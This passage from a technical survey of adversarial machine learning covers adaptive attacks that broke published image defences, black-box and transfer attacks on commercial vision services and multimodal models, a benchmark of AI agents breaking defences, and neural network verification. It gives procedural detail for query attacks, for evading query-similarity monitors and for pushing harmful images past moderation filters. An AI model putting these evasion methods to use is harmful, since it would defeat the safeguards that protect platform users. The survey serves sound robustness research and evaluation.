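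Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the jumps by averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had reduced accuracy to 18.50% on a network with the same defence.

An adaptive attack can also optimize the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences was a detector that adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the scores change too much. The developers knew attackers would look for pictures that withstand noise, so they tested the detector against PGD averaged over the noise, and still reported a detection rate of 71.4%. But PGD maximizes the wrong label's score, and the resulting pictures stood out because the network was far more confident about them than about ordinary ones.

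Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture of another class and altered the attacked picture until the network gave both nearly the same scores. The simplest version of the detector caught 17% of the altered pictures. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them, and the classifier mislabelled them all.

Two other defences were simpler to break. One complicated defence relied so heavily on random numbers that it mislabelled even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence made a mistake. Another took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically this changes nothing, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once the attackers removed this step.

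Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the original evaluations of these defences supported the claims. They did not conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless, and some might still help in another form.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that promised high robustness without adversarial training. It has three parts:

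1. The defence makes copies of the picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour, and feeds all the copies to the network together.
2. It takes a prediction from many layers of the network, not just the last. An attack that makes the last layer label a dog as a car often leaves the earlier layers still favouring "dog".
3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and finally takes the third-highest remaining score for each class. An attacker who forces one or two layers to give "car" a huge score gains very little.

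The defence's reported accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%. The 72% came from combining three copies of the defence and testing them on 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. A single copy scored 53%.

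Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they altered pictures to fool the network, the changes often looked like the target class to a person, as they do for many robust networks. They checked for gradient masking and thought it very unlikely.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code. They plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random numbers. They then tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every test picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

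CrossMax caused much of the problem because, as the attacker raises one layer's score, a different layer can become the third-highest, so the gradient's direction keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers, computed adversarial examples on that version, and transferred them to the real defence. Unlike the transfer attacks on k-winners-take-all, this one used a surrogate almost identical to the target. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after each change to the attack.

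| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random numbers | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging, a different loss, further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second team's attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The test used 100 images, so each figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far larger than this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues could not test the combined version that produced the 72% figure because its developers had not released it.

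An early version of the re-test contained a serious error. It reported an accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had broken the 8/255 limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes could add up to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, corrected the code and published the figures in the table. They now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to test them against the original images and defence, which makes such a mistake easier to catch.

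Fort stayed within the limit and measured an accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, a result he called preliminary. This is consistent with the 13.6%, since the networks differed, and is less than half of the 48% in the original paper.

Fort also objects to the test itself. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked pictures, a house that the network labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain", and most people agreed with the network. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, some of the network's answers are wrongly counted as errors. Two small pictures with a short list of possible answers are weak evidence for this, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes resembled anything.

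### Purification with image generators

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator, to try to remove the attacker's changes as well. Its randomness and its long chain of computations can each mask gradients. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews a 2025 re-test by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier evaluations had computed the gradients incorrectly and had purified each picture only once. When they corrected both faults, the reported robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified a picture several times and took a majority vote. According to Talluri, a second team confirmed this with its own testing system, DiffHammer.

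### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues include similar checks in their 2019 guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, as the Square Attack did on k-winners-take-all.
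- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures. It should always succeed, since it could replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger ε barely increases the attack's success.

Some of these signs were in the defenders' own papers. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network. When testing one of the thirteen later defences on handwritten digits, its developers allowed changes of up to 0.5, enough to turn every picture the same grey. Their attacks still did not reduce its accuracy to zero.

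A defence can be weak without showing any of these signs. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear red flags in the paper on the noise-based detector, partly because it reported little beyond the detection rates. They recommend publishing more detail, including a curve of accuracy against ε. Adversarial training also needs checking. Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular form of it, masks gradients under some training settings.

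### Does the result depend on the attacker?

One objection to adaptive tests is that they have no fixed procedure. The result depends on how skilled the attackers are, how long they work and whether their code is correct. This makes it hard to compare defences tested by different people, and a defence that experts have attacked may look worse than one that nobody has attacked. Tramèr and colleagues concede much of this. They write that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and none of their own attacks would have worked on all thirteen defences. A fixed test such as AutoAttack avoids the problem, but it can badly overstate robustness, as it did for Ensemble everything everywhere.

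The objection seems right about rankings but much weaker as a defence of a high score, because an unskilled attacker can only make a network look more robust than it is. Anyone can check the pictures from a successful attack by measuring the changes and running the classifier, and if they pass, it doesn't matter who made them.

Breaking a defence may also take less skill than it once did. Zhang and colleagues argue that it now takes patient use of known methods rather than new ideas, so developers could do most of this testing themselves before publishing. Many still don't test well enough. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name poor evaluation as one reason for slow progress in defending against even small changes to images.

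### AI agents as attackers

If breaking defences mostly takes patience, software might be able to do it. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can break defences without human help. It includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 cleaner versions from a self-study course. To collect the published defences, Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 suitable ones with public code, but could get only 46 of those to run.

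The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on the changes (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). It must return altered pictures, and it breaks a defence if accuracy on them falls below half the clean accuracy. The team's agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 published defences running, made 22 differentiable, completed a single gradient step on 13 and extended that to a full attack on 11, for a final score of 21%.

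The agent failed at the second stage on nine defences, mostly because they contained a step with no obvious smooth replacement. In one case it got past such a step with a made-up gradient that summed the pixel values, which was useless for an attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

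The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest published scores, from July 2025. It reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the course versions, while several agents together broke 37% and 87% respectively. Software had thus broken more than a third of the published defences without a person tailoring each attack, five years after Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this work could not be automated. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

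A high score here would not by itself refute the original papers. Some of the defences had published attacks that a model might have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help much in early tests. The team also warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so refuting a particular claim still requires attacking the developers' own version.

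## Attacks on commercial image services

A customer of a paid image-recognition service uploads a picture and gets back labels, sometimes with scores, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Unlike the attackers in the last section, an attacker using such a service cannot read its code or compute gradients through it. The attacker can instead compute adversarial examples on a surrogate model, estimate gradients from the scores, or search using the labels alone.

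### Training a surrogate from the service's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. These services trained a model on whatever data a customer uploaded. The researchers uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to each service, then attacked the resulting classifier using only the labels it returned. The models were made for the test and no other customers relied on them, but the researchers could not see or choose how the companies built them.

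The attacker first has to train a surrogate, which normally takes tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Papernot and colleagues got by with about a hundred and let the service label the rest:

1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the service and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled pictures.
4. Make a new picture from each old one by moving every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction that most changes the surrogate's score for the recorded label.
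5. Add the new pictures to the set and return to step 2.

The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The fourth step matters because the pictures it sends to the service come from regions where the label is likely to change, and those labels reveal the most about the service's decision boundaries. When the researchers used random noise to choose the new pictures, the surrogates failed to learn.

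"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" reports an attack on MetaMind that started from digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate trained to imitate MetaMind's model classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples computed on it fooled the real one. Starting from 150 digits in the standard test set raised this to 84.24%. With 800 queries and a very simple surrogate that scored each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels, 96.19% of adversarial examples fooled Amazon's model and 88.94% fooled Google's.

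These rates include the 5% to 8% of digits that the models misclassified even without an attack. The attack could also change each pixel by a large amount, up to ε = 0.3 in L∞, or about 76 brightness levels. A person can still read a black-and-white digit after such a change, but the same change would be obvious on a photograph.

Attackers can also use a surrogate to get around gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier of their own on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples computed directly on the classifier fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those from a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time, because the surrogate exposed weaknesses that masked gradients hid. When they trained the classifier with ε = 0.3 instead, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the surrogate was of little use once those weaknesses were gone.

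### Why attacks transfer

Two models trained for the same task tend to respond to the same features, so their gradients partly agree. Partial agreement is enough for an attack computed on one model to affect the other, as the linear classifier from the first section shows. It had 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who knew their signs could shift its score by 0.96 by changing each input value by 8/255. Suppose the attacker knows only a surrogate's weights, and 60% of their signs match the target's. The changes to the matching 60% of values shift the target's score in the intended direction and the other 40% shift it back, which leaves a fifth of the full effect, or 0.19. That is still 11 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size.

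The same example shows why several surrogates work better than one. Suppose the attacker has three surrogates, each matching the target on 60% of the signs, with independent errors. A majority vote gets 64.8% of the signs right and shifts the score by 0.29. Nine surrogates would shift it by 0.45. Real surrogates share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller, but a change that works against several models is still less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

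Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones, because the same change to the image must lead to the chosen label in both the surrogate and the target. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier attack on the image service Clarifai that used several surrogates, in which only 18% of the targeted examples worked.

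### Estimating a gradient from scores

Ilyas and colleagues did without a surrogate and measured the target's own slopes. If the service returns the probability P of a label, the attacker can nudge the picture x slightly in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two probabilities. Averaging over n directions gives an estimate of the gradient:

ĝ = 1/(2nσ) · the sum over i of [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

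Here σ is the size of the nudge, and each uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per colour value. Suppose σ is 0.001 and the probability of "dog" is 0.0212 after the forward nudge and 0.0208 after the backward one. The slope along uᵢ is 0.0004/0.002 = 0.2, so this pair adds 0.2 times uᵢ to the sum. If the probability falls along uᵢ, the slope is negative and the pair adds a negative multiple of uᵢ. The attacker then uses the estimate ĝ in place of the gradient in PGD.

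With 200 steps, 50 directions per step and two queries per direction, the attack takes 20,000 queries. Measuring each colour value separately, also with two queries each, would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient, because a picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values.

Fifty directions are enough, even though for a picture of this size the estimate typically lies at about 89 degrees to the true gradient and is nearly useless for a single step. The errors differ from step to step and largely cancel, while the small correct part accumulates.

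Many services don't return a full list of probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues measured how this affects targeted attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The last column of the table gives the cost of each attack at Clarifai's prices at the time, $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries | Cost per picture |
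|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

Hiding the scores thus made the attack about 300 times as expensive without preventing it.

Google Cloud Vision, the commercial target, returned scores for only a few labels, and the number varied from picture to picture. Google published no full list of possible labels. The team wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers as "dog", but "dog" was not among the labels returned for that photograph, so they had no score to increase. They started instead from a photograph of a dog. The attack alternated between moving the picture closer to the skiers and raising the score for "dog", while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final picture looked like the photograph of the skiers, with changes of up to 0.1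 per colour value, and the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

This demonstration used one picture, so it gives no success rate for the service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that it took about 170 steps and 20,000 queries.

### Square Attack

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help:

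1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in a stripe by either +ε or −ε.
2. Choose a random square and reset the shift inside it, again choosing +ε or −ε for each colour.
3. Query the model once. Keep the new square if the right label's lead has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

On a 32-by-32-pixel image, the squares might start at 7 pixels across. Every value stays at the edge of its permitted range, because the most harmful change to a linear classifier uses the full ε everywhere. Squares work better than scattered pixels because image networks combine neighbouring pixels, so a uniform block affects their computations more.

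Each attempt uses one query, compared with 100 for a gradient estimate from 50 pairs. The search also doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it, which is why AutoAttack includes it.

### Working from labels alone

If the service returns only a label, almost every small change to the image leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by adding random noise to the image 50 times and recording how well the target label held up. The 50 queries needed for each score explain most of the increase from about 50,000 queries to 2.7 million in the table.

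Boundary Attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues (2017), described in the first section, moves an already mislabelled picture along the boundary. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the picture the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Most random steps achieve little, so the attack needs many queries.

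HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright (2019), makes more progress in each round by working out which way the boundary faces. If the original picture is of a dog and the starting picture is of a cat, the boundary lies between the two.

1. Search for the boundary. Blend the two pictures half and half and query the blend. If the answer is "cat", the boundary lies nearer the dog, and if it is "dog", nearer the cat. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the original distance.
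2. Estimate the direction. Nudge the boundary picture in, say, 100 random directions and query each result. Add the nudges that give a wrong label, subtract those that give "dog", and take the average. The result points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
3. Step and search again. Move in that direction, then use step 1 to return to the boundary along the line towards the original.

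A two-dimensional example shows how this brings the picture closer to the original. The original is at (0, 0), and the label is wrong everywhere above the line y = 3. The first search might end at (4, 3), which is 5 units from the original. A step of 5 units straight up, directly across the boundary, leads to (4, 8). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (1.5, 3), which is 3.4 units from the original. One round has moved the picture 2.5 units along the boundary, and its distance from the original is already close to the minimum of 3.

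If each round uses 100 nudges and about ten search queries, 1,000 queries are enough for nine rounds. This helps explain the NIST taxonomy's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent attacks, although part of the difference may be that those attacks have easier goals than the targeted attacks of Ilyas and colleagues. These methods are also easy to obtain. Dreadnode's security-testing software includes Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack as ready-made tools.

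### Transfer to closed multimodal models

General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini accept both images and text, and many people now use them to describe images. Such a model typically contains an image encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings. The weights of these commercial models are secret, but CLIP, a family of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, is a natural surrogate because anyone can download it.

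Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three image encoders in an attack called M-Attack. The attacker chooses a source picture and a target picture. At each of 300 steps, the attack crops a random part of each picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then changes the source to make the two crops' embeddings more similar, on average across the three encoders. No colour value may change by more than 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The attack sends no queries to the commercial model until the picture is finished.

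The random crops were essential. Matching whole images instead produced the most similar embeddings on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, because the changes fitted the surrogates too closely. Using one encoder instead of three lowered the success rate by about 40%.

A model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so the researchers measured success by comparing captions. The attacked model captioned both the altered source and the target, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 pictures with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At ε = 8/255 the rates fell to 82%, 46% and 5%, and at 4/255 they fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

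A rating of 0.3 is a low bar. Li and colleagues also gave each target picture a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o's captions matched all of them only 13% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports M-Attack's success on GPT-4o as 22.4% when the rating must reach 0.8, and 6.4% at 0.9. The attack reliably made GPT-4o describe something related to the target, but the description was seldom accurate.

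Two papers improve the method. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from successive crops were almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Their M-Attack-V2 averages over ten crops at each step. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared CLIP with the encoders of two open multimodal models and found that some layers just before the last were more alike across the models than the last layers were. Their O-Attack therefore matches pictures across several late layers.

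*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes IAU-FOA, an attack that uses five surrogate models. It matches small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole pictures, and varies the brightness and colour balance during the attack. All the results in the table are for changes of up to 16/255.

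| Attack | Model attacked | Rating needed | Picture pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | above 0.3 | 100 | 95% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.3 | 100 | 29% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | above 0.3 | 100 | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | above 0.3 | 100 | 97% |
| O-Attack | GPT-5.4 | above 0.5 | 1,000 | 77.2% |
| O-Attack | Claude 4.6 | above 0.5 | 1,000 | 81.6% |
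| IAU-FOA | GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 0.5 | 1,000 | 61.4% |
| IAU-FOA | Claude Opus 5 | at least 0.5 | 1,000 | 75.6% |
| IAU-FOA | Gemini 3.7 Flash | at least 0.5 | 1,000 | 81.2% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the thresholds, pictures and judges differ. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, although it was also one of the models under attack. Their retest of the original M-Attack is more informative about progress, and it shows that newer models aren't necessarily harder to fool. The attack succeeded on 40% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than with GPT-4o, but on 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, far more than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

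Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In a test by Nie and colleagues, 64% of the pictures fooled GPT-5.5 when it answered directly, and 70% did when it was set to reason at length. A likely cause is that the reasoning starts from embeddings that the attack has already altered.

Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning an image before the model receives it. Across six commercial models, these lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, with JPEG compression helping least. The attack was not designed to counter the cleaning, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

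The attacks also work outside the APIs that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered image of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples and don't show how often the attacks succeed.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Query-based attacks can show up in a customer's uploads, because an attacker who is estimating a gradient sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, unlike an ordinary customer. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a defence that stores a compact description of each customer's recent queries and raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to many earlier ones, so that the company can block the account.

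The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that several users could split the queries. Blacklight, a later defence, therefore compares each new picture with queries from all accounts. To do this quickly, it reduces every picture to a set of short codes and looks for earlier pictures that share many of them.

Ryan Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 how to get past such monitors. Their attack first sends test queries and uses the rejections to learn how different two pictures must be to avoid being rejected. It then chooses nudges and steps that stay just beyond that distance. If the service rejects a query, the attack tries a different nudge or step. This raised the success rate of standard query attacks on several monitored models from almost 0% to almost 100%.

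Monitoring can still make an attack slower and more expensive, particularly if the service doesn't reveal which queries it has flagged. But it can't detect the preparation of a transfer attack like M-Attack, which happens entirely on the attacker's computer, so the service receives only one finished picture.

### Should an evaluation assume that the attacker knows the weights?

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues base their case for white-box tests on Kerckhoffs' principle, and the attacks above support it. Keeping the models secret did not stop attackers from fooling Amazon's model with 800 queries or GPT-4o with no queries at all. Black-box figures also go out of date quickly. In Nie and colleagues' tests, M-Attack fooled GPT-5.4 on 29.1% of pictures, while O-Attack fooled it on 77.2% using the same three surrogates. A company that had relied on the first figure would have underestimated the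 risk by more than half, even though its model had not changed.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems rather than gradient-based attacks. The team came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton. Their evidence includes the phishing study from the first section, in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images. If simple methods work, a criminal has no reason to train surrogate models, and a company that spends its budget on resisting gradient attacks may remain vulnerable to simpler ones.

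*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also takes up the argument. It reviews cases often cited as real-world attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection systems, which don't normally answer outsiders' queries.

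This evidence comes only from attacks that someone noticed, and a small computed change is harder to notice than a blurred logo. It also doesn't show that an attacker without gradients is weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that such an attacker could follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack by choosing candidate changes at random and keeping the best, as Square Attack does.

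Someone who wants to post violent pictures has a clear motive to fool a moderation filter, whereas few people gain from making a service mistake skiers for a dog. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on pictures that a moderator should reject. It lowered the share that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7% to 1.0%. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument would still apply if cropping or blurring the same pictures worked equally well.

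A white-box test is the right way to check a claim that a model is robust, because the model's secret details can leak and an attacker without them can partly make up for it with a surrogate model. The test is much less useful to a company comparing ordinary, undefended services. All of them would probably score close to 0%, whether an attack takes 800 queries or a million, so the company needs to know how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. By that measure, computed attacks have become more practical since 2022. The code for M-Attack, O-Attack and IAU-FOA is public, so an attacker can run these methods without having to work them out.

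## Proving bounds for small networks

A verifier can prove that an image is safe, which an attack cannot do, by showing that the margin stays above zero for every permitted change. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests verifiers every year. Each case consists of a neural network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. For an image classifier, the property is usually that no change of up to ε alters the label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which 13 verifiers competed.

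### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample in every case. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve but doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a robustness proof shows that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. For example, a proof may show that a network labels every permitted version of a dog picture as a cat. Certified accuracy therefore counts a picture only if its label is both correct and proven stable.

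### Why exact answers can take so long

Most of the competition's networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive (the ReLU is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). If every ReLU stayed in a known state, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, whose minimum is easy to find. But some ReLUs may switch as the picture changes. With 50 that can switch, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

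Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, by running the network once. Finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle of the following kind. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the solver must satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1". A network can encode the puzzle in two parts:

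- One ReLU checks each clause. For the example, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- The inputs may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so more ReLUs compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle. A complete verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found an algorithm that does this.

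This result concerns the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. The competition includes 100 networks that encode logic puzzles in a similar way, each with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved them all.

### Two ways to bound a small network

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Each input is 0.5 in the original "picture" and may change by up to 0.1, so x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes

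a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = b − 2a − 0.5

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does b. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so IBP cannot prove that the margin stays positive.

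The result is too pessimistic because intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same inputs, so it combines values that can't occur together. For b to be 0.8, both inputs must be 0.4, which makes a 0. For a to be 0.2, the inputs must be 0.6 and 0.4, which makes b 1.0.

Linear bounds keep it. Over the range from −0.2 to 0.2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two endpoints, which gives

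a ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

The other ReLU is always on, so b is exactly x₁ + x₂. Substituting both into the margin gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.7

The smallest x₂ is 0.4, so the margin is at least +0.1 and the label is safe. The margin is exactly +0.1 at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, so this bound is the true minimum.

CROWN, a widely used method, does the same for deep networks. It works backwards from the margin, replacing each undecided ReLU with a straight line, until only a weighted sum of the pixel values is left. When it needs a line below the ReLU, it can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound weaker.

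### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are not always enough. Suppose the same network has a margin of b − a − 0.75. Intervals now give −0.15 and linear bounds give −0.05, so neither proves the label safe. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, according to the state of the undecided ReLU:

- If it is off, a is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05.
- If it is on, a is x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.75, which is again at least 0.05.

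Every permitted input falls under one of the two cases, so the label is safe. This method is called branch and bound. If a case still has a bound below zero, the verifier splits it on another ReLU. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Each split can double the number of cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds prove most cases early.

The program α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines this search with α-CROWN bounds and runs on a graphics processor. The β refers to how it handles splits. Each split adds a condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂ in the second case above, and β-CROWN includes these conditions in the bound to tighten it further. The program also derives extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values. For small networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake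 did for handwritten digits.

The competition also included a simple program, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and then stops. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. Branching explains only part of the difference, because SuperSimple also ran on fewer benchmarks. Its simple methods were still enough for many cases, including 149 of 150 in a malware-classification set.

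### The 2026 results

A program gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for a timeout, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time, assuming the organisers catch every mistake. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best program on each benchmark scores 100. The main track has 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

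| Program | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also one of the competition's organisers, created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines mostly known techniques.

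The networks and permitted changes vary widely, as this selection shows. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Weights | Permitted change | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 | 100% |
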